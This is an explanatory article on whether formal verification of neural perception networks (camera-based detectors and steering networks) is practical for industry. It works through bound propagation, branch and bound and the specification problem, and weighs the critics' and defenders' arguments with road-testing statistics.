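# Is Formal Verification of Perception Networks Practical for Industry?

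## What it means to verify a perception network

Formally verifying a neural network means proving a guarantee about its output that holds for every input in a declared set, including inputs nobody has tried. A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into a description of the scene, such as the positions of pedestrians and lane edges, or directly into a driving command. The extreme case is an end-to-end steering network, which turns camera pixels into a steering command without any intermediate steps written by engineers. Researchers and engineers disagree about whether industry can practically verify networks like these, and much of that disagreement depends on exactly what is being proved.

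A proof is possible because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function, f, whose parameters can all be inspected. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds constants, and passes each result through a simple non-linear function. The most common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear, but the large number of pieces makes proofs difficult.

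### Testing and proving

A test runs f on one input and checks the output. Even a million tests leave the inputs between them unchecked. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored neural networks as a replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call this insufficient to prove that the networks have no faulty behaviour, because their inputs vary continuously and no finite set of encounters can cover them all.

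Even for a small image, testing leaves nearly all the possible variations unchecked. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is stored as 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number can stay the same or move one whole step up or down on the usual 256-step brightness scale. No human would see the difference, but there are up to 3^3,072 such pictures, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

This matters because networks do not reliably behave the same way on near-identical inputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) traces the interest in verifying them to the discovery that even very accurate image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters the pixels imperceptibly. A verifier handles this by calculating with the whole set of inputs at once, treating the 3^3,072 pictures and everything between them as one object.

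### The specification

Before it can calculate anything, a verifier needs a specification: a mathematical statement of which inputs are under consideration and which outputs are allowed for them. Nearly all specifications have the same form:

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

X is the set of inputs that the claimed guarantee covers, and Y is the set of allowed outputs. A single x in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample and refutes the property. A network can satisfy its specification and still produce any output on an image outside X.

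For ACAS Xu, writing down X and Y is fairly natural because each input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can turn a sentence about flying into limits on numbers. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, and chooses between them using the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. For example, the requirement "If the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards us, never advise clear of conflict" becomes five intervals on the inputs and one condition on the scores.

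Even here, the first version of a requirement can be slightly wrong. Katz and colleagues checked a property stating that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier correctly found that the property failed on 35 networks, but inspection showed that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn command they may keep recommending a turn even though the other aircraft is far away.

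A camera network's inputs are much harder for an engineer to interpret. There are thousands of them at least, and no single one represents "pedestrian" or "distance". One input might be the amount of green at one point in the picture, while a pedestrian is a pattern across many inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists problems with 3,072 inputs for the small pictures above, about 150,000 for a standard photograph classifier, and 1.2 million in a benchmark named after the avionics company Collins Aerospace.

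So people who verify image networks usually start from a particular image and make a claim about its neighbourhood. This is local robustness: the output stays the same, or nearly so, for all inputs within a small distance of one given input. Cordeiro and colleagues write it with two small constants. If x₀ is the given image, then

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ.

The constant ε limits how far the input may move, and δ limits how far the output may move in response. The double bars stand for a distance, which the specifier has to choose. For images, it is usually the largest change in any single pixel value. The input set is then a pixel ball, which contains every image whose pixels each differ from the corresponding pixel of x₀ by at most ε. For a classifier, the top label normally just has to stay the same. For a steering network, δ is an angle. If f steers 2 degrees to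 the left on x₀ and δ is half a degree, f must steer between 1.5 and 2.5 degrees to the left on every image in the ball.

Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe two variants of local robustness. Targeted robustness rules out only one particular answer near a given input. For a network that predicts a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast, for example, it may be enough to prove that a "fast" case never comes out as "slow". Sensitivity varies one input variable and holds the others fixed. Both authors note that all these guarantees cover only small regions around individual points. Local robustness also compares f only with itself, so if the network mistakes x₀ for an empty road, a proof of robustness shows that it makes the same mistake on all the nearby inputs the proof covers.

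### Possible verdicts

Given a network and a specification, a verifier can return one of three results: the property holds, the property fails and the verifier provides a counterexample, or the verifier cannot determine which, perhaps because time ran out.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. A verifier can be one without the other. For example, one that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound but not complete. Proofs from a sound but incomplete verifier are still valid, though it may leave some properties undecided. Researchers call an output certified when a verifier has proved that it stays within the chosen limit. The term does not imply approval by a regulator.

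The soundness proofs for almost every tool assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. Katz and colleagues ran their method in floating-point arithmetic for speed. They added safeguards to keep the rounding error small, but wrote that these do not guarantee soundness.

### Pushing a range through a network

The basic technique is bound propagation: push the input set through the layers to obtain a range that the output cannot leave. Two neurons are enough to show how it works and how it goes wrong. Let the input be a single number s between 0 and 1, and let the output be

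y = ReLU(2s − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2s).

The input s could be the brightness of a scene, from night at 0 to glaring low sun at 1, and the output y the number of degrees the steering strays. When s is above 0.5, the second ReLU is zero and y equals 2s − 1. When s is below 0.5, the first ReLU is zero and y equals 1 − 2s. So y falls from 1 at either end to 0 in the middle, and its true range is 0 to 1. Suppose the steering must never stray by more than 1.2 degrees. The network meets this requirement, but a verifier has to prove it without the graph of y.

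The simplest way is to carry plain intervals forward.

1. The input s lies in [0, 1].
2. The first neuron receives 2s − 1, which lies in [−1, 1]. The second receives 1 − 2s, which also lies in [−1, 1].
3. Each ReLU cuts off the negative part, which leaves [0, 1] for each.
4. The sum of two numbers in [0, 1] lies in [0, 2].

The calculation gives an upper limit of 2, twice the true maximum, so the proof of 1.2 fails. For y to equal 2, both ReLUs would have to output 1. The first does so only when s = 1 and the second only when s = 0, and no scene is both pitch dark and glaring. The limit is too high because step 3 keeps a separate interval for each neuron and does not record that both depend on the same s.

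A computed range may be too wide but never too narrow, because each interval contains all the values that the neuron can really take, plus possibly some that it cannot. If this is true of one layer, it is true of the next, and so on up to the output. If the output range fits inside Y, the property holds. If part of the range lies outside Y, as with [0, 2] and [0, 1.2], the right answer is "unknown", because the values outside Y may all be impossible.

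Sampling errs the opposite way, by underestimating the range of outputs. Someone who tries s = 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 gets the outputs 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and might wrongly conclude that the steering never strays by more than 0.9 degrees. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, estimates output ranges by sampling and then searching near the extremes. Ladner and colleagues reproduce its developer's description of a "holds" verdict reached this way as high-confidence but unsound.

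### Keeping the connection to the input

Bounding each neuron by a straight line in the input, instead of by two fixed numbers, remedies the lost connection. Replacing a kinked function with straight lines above and below it is called a linear relaxation. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a version of this method that several of today's tools build on.

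Take a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its graph is flat up to zero and then rises. A straight line from the left end of that graph to the right end lies above it everywhere in between, and the formula for the line is

u / (u − l) × (z − l).

In the example l is −1 and u is 1 for both neurons, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. For the first neuron z is 2s − 1, and the line becomes simply s. For the second z is 1 − 2s, and the line becomes 1 − s. Add them:

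y ≤ s + (1 − s) = 1.

The s cancels, which the plain intervals did not capture, so the upper limit is 1 at any brightness. That is the true maximum, and the requirement of 1.2 degrees is proved on the first attempt.

Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 can serve as the lower limit, because it never rises above the ReLU anywhere in the range. CROWN picks slope 1 when u is at least as large as the absolute value of l, and slope 0 otherwise. Here both neurons get slope 1, so the lower lines are 2s − 1 and 1 − 2s, which add up to 0. The resulting range is [0, 1], which is exact.

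In a deep network the same substitution runs backwards, layer by layer, from the output to the input. To bound the output from above, the method uses the upper line for each neuron whose weight is positive, and so pushes the output up, and the lower line for each neuron whose weight is negative. The result is one linear expression in the pixels. Its maximum over a pixel ball is its value at the central image plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so no search is needed. The method first needs l and u for every neuron, which it gets by running the same procedure on each earlier layer. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the network, whereas that of exact methods can grow exponentially.

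Zhang and colleagues use these bounds to find how large a ball they can certify around a given image. They guess an ε, try the proof, enlarge the ball if it succeeds, shrink it if it fails, and repeat. The final ε is again one-sided, because the network may well be robust over a larger ball than they can certify with these bounds.

The exact result in the example was partly luck, and a small change to the input range makes the bound loose. If the brightness s runs only from 0 to 0.75, the true minimum of y is still 0, at s = 0.5. The first neuron's input now runs from −1 to 0.5, so the CROWN rule gives it slope 0, while the second neuron's runs from −0.5 to 1 and gets slope 1. The lower lines add up to 1 − 2s, which is −0.5 at s = 0.75. Plain intervals would have given the correct 0. Linear relaxation is usually tighter than intervals, but not always. Choosing the same slope for both neurons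 fixes this case, and newer versions of CROWN tune the slopes by gradient ascent until the bound stops improving.

### Splitting

The other way to tighten a bound is to split the input range and bound each part separately. Suppose we split the range of s at 0.5 and use plain intervals again. On the lower half, 2s − 1 is never positive, so the first ReLU outputs exactly 0 and the second lies in [0, 1]. On the upper half, these ranges are swapped. Each half gives [0, 1], so that bound holds for the whole range. Plain intervals now give the right answer because the impossible combination can't arise within either half.

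Branch and bound is a systematic way to split the input set when a good cut isn't known in advance. It first bounds the output over the whole set and stops if the bound is good enough. Otherwise, it splits the set, bounds each part, and keeps splitting only the parts that still fail. The run below uses plain intervals, a limit of 1.2 degrees, and a deliberately poor first cut at 0.25.

| Part of the input | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Range for y | Below 1.2? |
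|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | unknown |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | yes |
| 0.25 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | unknown |
| 0.25 to 0.625 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.75 | yes |
| 0.625 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 to 1 | yes |

The three parts cover the whole range and each one passes, so the property holds. If the requirement were 0.8 degrees, the parts at the two ends would keep failing however finely the verifier split them, because the steering there deviates by a full degree. Splitting alone cannot settle such a case, so the verifier also has to run the network on concrete inputs, such as s = 1, which gives a counterexample.

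Splitting up the input works when there are five inputs, but halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values just once would give 2^3,072 parts. Tools for image networks therefore tend to split on the ReLUs. One branch assumes that a given neuron's input is positive and the other that it is negative, so the neuron is linear in each branch. In the example, this is equivalent to splitting the input at s = 0.5. Once every ReLU has a fixed side, the whole network is linear on that part of the input, and the remaining question can be answered exactly. The method is complete because the number of combinations is finite, but it can require a lot of computation because n ReLUs allow up to 2^n combinations. For one ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, that limit is about 10^90.

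Today's exact methods began in 2017 with Reluplex, an algorithm that Katz and colleagues built for ACAS Xu. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU's input and output as two variables, whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function while it searches for a counterexample. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to determine the rest. Even so, proving one property on 41 of the ACAS Xu networks took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and four more networks timed out.

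In the 2026 competition, three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. One of the three tools was α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, which combines the linear bounds described above with branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that searches for counterexamples and then computes CROWN-style bounds without splitting, proved 54 of the 139 cases where the property held.

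## The case that verification does not apply to perception

Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan, of the London safety consultancy Adelard, argue against verification in a few paragraphs of guidance on machine-learning models for autonomous vehicles. The University of York still publishes this guidance, which has the same title as the guidance by Grese and Pasareanu. It is undated, but it is a shortened version of a chapter that Khlaaf and Ryan wrote for *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020). They write for people who have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They therefore ask which claim in that argument a proof about a network would support. They cannot find one that would be supported by a proof of local robustness,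 the property that researchers most often prove.

Khlaaf and Ryan start from how formal methods work on ordinary software. An engineer decides what a braking controller must do, writes code to do it, and proves that the code does it. Machine learning breaks this sequence because the design of such systems determines "how they learn, but not what they will learn", a point Khlaaf and Ryan take from a 2003 NASA report. They add that source code alone does not reveal a network's behaviour. This objection is less serious, since a verifier works on the trained weights as well as the code. The larger problem is that nobody has decided what the network should compute.

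Khlaaf and Ryan accept that verification works where that decision exists. ACAS Xu was a lookup table before anyone trained a network to replace it, so its developers had already specified it, and the properties that Katz and colleagues checked were ordinary system requirements. Khlaaf and Ryan conclude that constraint-based methods like Reluplex suit only systems specified well enough that engineers could have programmed them conventionally. In the longer chapter, they expect some planning units, which choose a vehicle's path, to qualify. They say perception systems do not, because the specifications are "not bounded" and do not lend themselves to constraints that a tool could prove. They don't define "not bounded", but presumably they mean that the list of situations a camera must handle has no natural end, whereas every input to ACAS Xu has a minimum and a maximum.

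ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers specify each component completely and then check it against the specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) credits Spanfelner and colleagues with noticing that perception may violate this assumption, and asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives a reason why such a specification is hard to write. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and there is evidence that rules define such categories only in part and that examples are needed for the rest. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports the inference that a perception system cannot be fully verified if nobody can fully specify it.

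The word "fully" matters in that inference because a system without a complete specification can still have properties that people can state. In an example from the 2017 analysis, a program filters out false detections by using the fact that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall. To conclude that verification is useless for perception, a critic also has to show that the properties people can state are not worth proving.

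### The argument step by step

Khlaaf and Ryan do not number their steps, but at full strength the argument comes to this:

1. A verifier needs a specification written as formulas.
2. Engineers who write a program by hand have a specification, or could produce one, because they chose what the program does. Engineers who train a network choose its architecture, its data and its training procedure, and none of these is a specification.
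3. The perception requirements that matter for safety concern things in the scene, such as "detect every pedestrian in the vehicle's path".
4. Nobody can write a formula over pixel values that picks out the images containing such a thing.
5. So nobody can hand a verifier the requirements that matter for safety.
6. The properties that people can write over pixel values, chiefly local robustness, support no claim that a safety case needs.
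7. So formal verification contributes nothing to the safety case for a perception network.

### The pedestrian detector

Let f be a pedestrian detector, and let P(x) mean "image x contains a pedestrian". The requirement has the usual form:

for every x with P(x), f(x) reports a pedestrian.

The verifier has every weight of the network f. It also needs P as a formula over pixel values, and it is hard to see where that formula could come from.

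Rules that define a person by an upright shape, a head, two legs and certain proportions would miss someone in a wheelchair and a child with only their feet visible beneath a parked van, and they would count a statue as a person. An engineer could add a rule to fix each error, but would have no way to know when the list was complete.

People could label images by hand instead. The labels would mostly be right, but they would determine P only for those images, and a finite list of labelled images is just a test set.

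The remaining option is to define P using a second program, d, so that an image counts as containing a pedestrian whenever d reports one. The verifier can then run, and if it succeeds, it proves that f reports a pedestrian whenever d does. If d misses people in dark coats at night, f may miss them too and still pass. And if d never missed anyone, the manufacturer should use d in the car instead of f.

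The precondition is therefore what the network was built to compute. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani et al., 2019) makes the same argument, although its aim is to verify perception. The property to be proved is that, for any image containing pedestrians, whatever the weather or camera angle, the car detects and avoids them all. *CAMUS* observes that no exact characterisation of a pedestrian exists, and that anyone who could read the number and positions of pedestrians off an image without error would already have solved the original problem. It adds that ACAS Xu avoids this difficulty because its inputs already include the intruder's position, supplied by other equipment.

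Widening the input set to every possible image would not help. That set includes every grid of pixel values, and nearly all of these look like static, which has no clear right answer.

### Three objections to local robustness

Local robustness is a partial substitute for the missing formula. A person confirms that one image, x₀, shows a pedestrian. The verifier then proves that the network reports a pedestrian for every image in the pixel ball around x₀, so one human label serves for the whole ball. Khlaaf and Ryan have three objections to this.

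Khlaaf and Ryan object that meaningful regions and manipulations are hard to define. Suppose a pedestrian at dusk wears a coat 8 brightness steps lighter than the road behind it, and that ε, the most any pixel may change, is 4 steps. The ball then contains an image in which the coat is 4 steps darker and the road 4 steps lighter, so the coat is indistinguishable from the road. The specification still requires the network to report a pedestrian. When a cloud moves off the sun, the whole picture may brighten by 20 steps, which puts it far outside the ball even though the scene is the same. In the longer chapter, Khlaaf and Ryan cite research showing that distance between pixel values is a poor proxy for what people see. Among images equally far from one original, some look obviously different from it, while others take a viewer a long time to tell apart from it.

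They also call current neighbourhoods arbitrary and conservative. An engineer cannot tell from a vehicle's hazard analysis whether ε should be 2 steps or 10.

The remaining objection is that nobody can list all the points near which the output should stay constant, because nobody can predict all future inputs. Human labels therefore cannot provide a full specification. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a camera that takes 30 pictures a second moves almost half a metre between pictures. Kerbs and lane markings land on different pixels, and the values of those pixels change by much more than a few steps. A proof around one frame therefore usually does not cover the next frame, let alone images of a street the car has never visited.

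The chapter in Bloomfield and colleagues adds that research on local robustness tends to assume an attacker who is given an image and must alter it so slightly that no human notices. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign doesn't need to do this, since they can cover the sign.

Khlaaf and Ryan conclude that they cannot see what claim in a safety case local robustness would support. A proof of local robustness covers only small changes to chosen images, so it cannot support a claim as broad as "The detector finds the pedestrians on these roads." It can establish that "Slight camera noise will not make the detector lose a pedestrian," but only for the chosen images. An engineer would still need to argue separately that those images represent the ones the car will encounter, and that argument would look much like the one for an ordinary test set.

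Part of their case is out of date. They call the research field an infant one and describe tools that had handled networks with fewer than a dozen to some hundreds of hidden neurons, whereas the 2026 competition included far larger problems. But none of the three objections depends on how fast a verifier runs, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still uses local robustness as its test property and describes it as frequently studied in image classification.

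Khlaaf and Ryan do not oppose formal methods in general, either. They used Polyspace, a commercial tool that analyses code without running it, to check the source code of YOLO, an object detector. Their project partners had used YOLO in an early prototype of a golf buggy's speed control. They found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights. These are all faults in conventional code, where engineers agree on what counts as a fault.

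### What supporters of formal methods concede

The central step in this argument is that nobody can write the formula for "pedestrian". Many of the people who build verification tools accept this, which is more telling than agreement from the method's critics.

In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues say that a formal specification is "very hard, if not impossible" to write for a task that mimics human perception. Their Berkeley group's toolkit paper, *VERIFAI* (2019), uses "extremely difficult" instead of "very hard". Seshia's 2021 lecture slides, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, sum up the problem with the question "How do you specify 'a car'?"

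They also agree about local robustness. Seshia and colleagues consider it useful for exposing weaknesses but insufficient alone, because some misclassifications matter much more than others. Seshia's slides illustrate this with an automatic emergency braking system that relies on an image classifier. The classifier gets two images wrong, and one error is of no concern while the other is a real hazard. Both count as the same kind of failure under local robustness, because the difference lies in what the car would do next.

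They propose specifying the whole vehicle instead, by requiring that its distance from every obstacle exceed some minimum whenever it is moving. This requirement is easy to formalise and does not refer to pixels. They use it to derive constraints on the images fed to the network, but they describe these constraints as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network. They remain optimistic about formal methods for autonomous vehicles, but their view on giving the perception network its own specification is close to Khlaaf and Ryan's.

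With CAMUS, Girard-Satabin and colleagues hope to take the definition of a pedestrian from the simulator that generates the images. In their demonstration, the images are small black-and-white grids, an obstacle is a single white pixel, and the network must raise an alarm if any pixel in the bottom half is white. P takes one line to write here because an obstacle is defined as a white pixel. They acknowledge that the example is simplistic, and they had no experimental results when they described it.

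Six years later, *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes two of the CAMUS researchers, still describes functional specifications for inputs such as images as often impractical and perhaps impossible. It gives this as the reason the field concentrates on local robustness, which remains well defined. It also criticises the standard language for submitting problems to verifiers, which permits only linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, so researchers cannot express richer requirements directly.

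*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for proving that a whole vehicle or aircraft is safe when it relies on a neural network for vision. It gives an especially clear version of the specification problem. A lane detector should estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane to within some margin of the true distance. This requirement is reasonable and easy to write down, but the network receives only a picture, and the true distance is not one of its inputs. Mitra and colleagues therefore state that neural network verifiers cannot check requirements of this kind, which they call perception contracts.

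They list other obstacles:

- Perception networks can have billions of parameters, which in their view rules out formal verification for most realistic state-of-the-art networks.
- Cameras and surroundings are hard to model. One method that computes what an idealised camera would see needed about an hour for its largest artificial scenes, which had up to 800 triangle edges, although a later refinement scaled substantially better.
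- Many guarantees rest on a model of the network's errors that researchers estimated from recorded data. Such a guarantee is valid only while the vehicle stays within a narrow operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work.
- Labelled data are plentiful in simulators and expensive on real roads, and the simulator may not resemble the road.
- Manufacturers keep retraining their networks, and how to carry a proof over from the old weights to the new ones is an open question.

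Apart from the missing specification, these difficulties all concern scale, modelling or upkeep. They make proofs resource-intensive and limited in scope, which is a separate objection from the claim that nobody can state what to prove.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) also lists the lack of applicable verification techniques as an open problem, but its call for "specifications unique to AI, with corresponding mathematical frameworks" nearly repeats a recommendation in Bloomfield and colleagues. The two should therefore count as one opinion rather than as independent support for the critics.

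### The strong claim and the weak claim

Khlaaf and Ryan's guidance contains two claims that need different evidence. The strong claim is that verification is inapplicable in principle, so that no improvement in tools would let anyone state and prove a perception requirement that matters for safety. The weak claim is that engineers can prove some things about perception networks, but the proofs give too little assurance to justify their cost. In the longer chapter, they hedge the strong claim, writing that vision systems "may be intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties of interest. The York guidance does not hedge its claim about perception in this way.

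The strong claim is universal, so a single good example would refute it. The example's requirement would have to come from an analysis of what can go wrong with the vehicle, since critics could fairly dismiss a property chosen because a tool could verify it. Its precondition would have to be a formula that one can evaluate without first recognising what is in the picture. A limit on how much fog can change the steering might qualify, if fog can be written as an operation on pixels and the limit relates to a real hazard.

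The pedestrian argument does not rule out such an example. It shows only that one very important requirement has no usable formula. To extend that conclusion to every requirement that matters, the critics must assume, in the third step of their argument, that all such requirements are about recognising things in the scene. Khlaaf and Ryan do not defend that assumption, and it is the most doubtful step in the strong claim. Still, a successful fog proof would not make the pedestrian detector's requirement any easier to write, and neither would faster verifiers.

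Recent writers who want to supplement or replace network verification tend to make the weak claim. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), which proposes monitoring perception components during operation, grants that proofs about networks give strong guarantees before deployment and are valuable where tractable. It argues, however, that they are hard to scale to production models, are limited in the properties they can express, and cannot replace run-time defences. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) likewise limits network verification to networks "of modest size" and describes perception with probabilities instead. Both positions are milder than that of Khlaaf and Ryan, who doubted that local robustness gives any assurance.

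Refuting the weak claim requires a comparison. One team could test a network while another verifies it on the same budget, to see which finds more hazards. It would also count against the claim if an independent assessor accepted a proof in place of a substantial programme of testing. Or a company could count how many of its recorded perception failures fell inside an input set that a verifier could have covered. A large share would count heavily against the weak claim, and a share near zero would support it. Khlaaf and Ryan give no such figures for cost or assurance gained, so their version of the weak claim rests on expert judgement about the tools and properties of around 2020.

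## The case that verification is useful for perception

Defenders of verification mostly concede that nobody can write a formula for "pedestrian". Their case starts with the alternative manufacturers would usually rely on, a long campaign of tests. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) apply verification to small end-to-end steering networks in a simulator. They argue that adding more tests cannot solve the problem with test cases, which is "that they are finite".

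### The gaps between tests

Fog strength, s, can take any value from 0 (no fog) to 1 (the thickest fog the car will ever meet). Driving the car at s = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gives eleven results, but none for s = 0.41. If other conditions vary too, testing every combination of eleven strengths of fog, eleven heights of the sun and eleven levels of road wetness already takes 1,331 drives, and closer spacing would take many more.

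A ReLU network's output never jumps, so the steering at s = 0.41 will be close to the steering at s = 0.4. How close depends on how steeply the output can change with s, and tests alone don't show that.

The two-neuron network from the first section computes y = ReLU(2s − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2s). Tests at s = 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 found a largest deviation of 0.8 degrees, but the true maximum is 1. A ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so the first term rises by at most 2 per unit of s and the second falls by at most 2. The slope of y therefore stays between −2 and 2. Each end of the range is 0.1 away from the nearest test, so y cannot exceed 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 = 1 there, and the same reasoning gives at most 0.8 between the tests. Together, the four tests and the slope limit prove the correct maximum. Using the slope limit to fill the gaps is already verification, because the limit is derived from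 the weights and applies to every s.

Testing is enough when a computer can try every input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes this for networks with discretised inputs, checking the output for every allowed input against a formally defined right answer. This is impossible for camera images with thousands of pixel values, because there are too many possible images to try.

Khlaaf and Ryan could accept this whole argument that testing leaves gaps. But a proof fills a gap only if someone has described the disturbance mathematically, and they doubt that anyone can do so for the disturbances that matter.

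### How far a test fleet would have to drive

Another problem with road testing is that fatal accidents are rare. Ghalan and colleagues quote a 2016 calculation, based on German accident statistics, for motorways with one fatal accident per 662 million km. Showing an improvement on that rate at 5% significance would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres.

It assumes that accidents happen independently and at a constant rate. If a vehicle has one fatal accident every D kilometres on average and drives T kilometres, the expected number of accidents is λ = T/D, and the probability of exactly k accidents is

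P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The test has to be long enough that a vehicle no safer than human drivers would pass by luck at most 5% of the time. If the rule allows no fatal accidents, a vehicle as dangerous as human drivers passes with probability e^(−T/D), where T is the length of the test and D is the average distance human drivers travel per fatal accident. That probability falls to 5% when T is about three times D, or 2 billion km. Most good vehicles would fail too, because a vehicle must be 4.3 times as safe as human drivers to have an even chance of driving that far without a fatal accident.

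Allowing a few accidents is fairer to a good vehicle but makes the test longer. Working the formula through for D = 662 million km gives these figures:

| Fatal accidents allowed | Test distance (billion km) | Times safer than human drivers for an even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 1.6 |

The published 6.62 billion km corresponds to the row with five accidents, rounded down to ten times D. At that distance, a vehicle no safer than human drivers would pass 6.7% of the time, slightly above the 5% limit, so the distance that meets the limit is nearer 7 billion km. More importantly, Ghalan and colleagues quote the number without saying that it assumes a vehicle about twice as safe as human drivers, and that even such a vehicle has only about a 50% chance of passing. A smaller improvement would take more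 driving to show.

Mercedes-Benz drove 36 million test kilometres, less than a hundredth of that distance, before releasing one generation of its E-Class. The test also has to start again whenever the manufacturer changes the system. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a similar rule in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction. The shortest permitted test fails if any hazardous event occurs, and the testers may not simply drive further, because that would raise the chance of passing by luck.

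Other calculations give even larger distances. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, calculates that demonstrating a fatality rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers would take 30 billion miles. For perception alone, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) starts from one fatal accident per 250 million km and requires fatal accidents caused by perception errors to be 20 to 1,000 times rarer, since perception accounts for only part of the risk and the automated car should be safer overall. Demonstrating this would take 15 billion to 750 billion km without an accident.

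These numbers are a strong argument against relying on road testing alone, but they don't favour network verification over simulation or any other source of evidence. A proof can still reduce the driving required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses Bayesian statistics to combine test results with confidence engineers already have on other grounds. In one example, this cuts the fatality-free distance required from 275 million miles to 69 million. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) names formal verification and systematic testing as the two main sources of such prior knowledge. However, the reduction is valid only if the prior confidence is justified, and a proof that fog barely changes the steering is weak evidence about fatal accidents from all causes.

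### Ruling out one class of failure

The defenders' most important argument is that a proof can be useful without showing that a network detects every pedestrian. A perception network can fail in many ways, and a proof can rule out one of them for every input in the declared set, including rare cases that testers would probably miss. Engineers have to deal with the other failures by other means. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* asks what the specification for a pedestrian would be, but it also recommends requiring partial specifications where possible.

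Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, give an industrial example. Five of them work at Airbus. Their prototype network looks at a small greyscale picture taken from a taxiing aircraft and decides whether it shows an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. One of their properties concerns brightness. For a given image x, the input set contains every image

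x + b, with −β ≤ b ≤ β,

where b is one number added to every pixel. The proof shows that none of these changes the network's answer.

This avoids one of the critics' objections to pixel balls. The smallest non-zero β that Elboher and colleagues tried was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which allows brightness to change by about 25 steps. Even that set includes the 20-step brightening from the previous section, when a cloud moves off the sun. Verification is also easier because the set has a single unknown instead of one per pixel. A second property does the same for contrast by scaling every pixel's difference from a fixed average.

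They found the classifier considerably more sensitive to noise, where each pixel may change independently, than to changes in brightness or contrast. They call this somewhat reassuring because engineers can reduce some camera noise, whereas weather, time of day and scenery vary in an "effectively infinite" number of ways.

A property like this contradicts *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which holds that learning from data makes it impossible to define specific safety constraints. It also undermines the critics' assumption that every safety-relevant perception requirement is about recognising things in the scene, because engineers can set a brightness limit without defining a person or a vehicle. Cordeiro and colleagues add that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because robustness concerns inputs outside the data set. Engineers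 therefore have to specify it separately.

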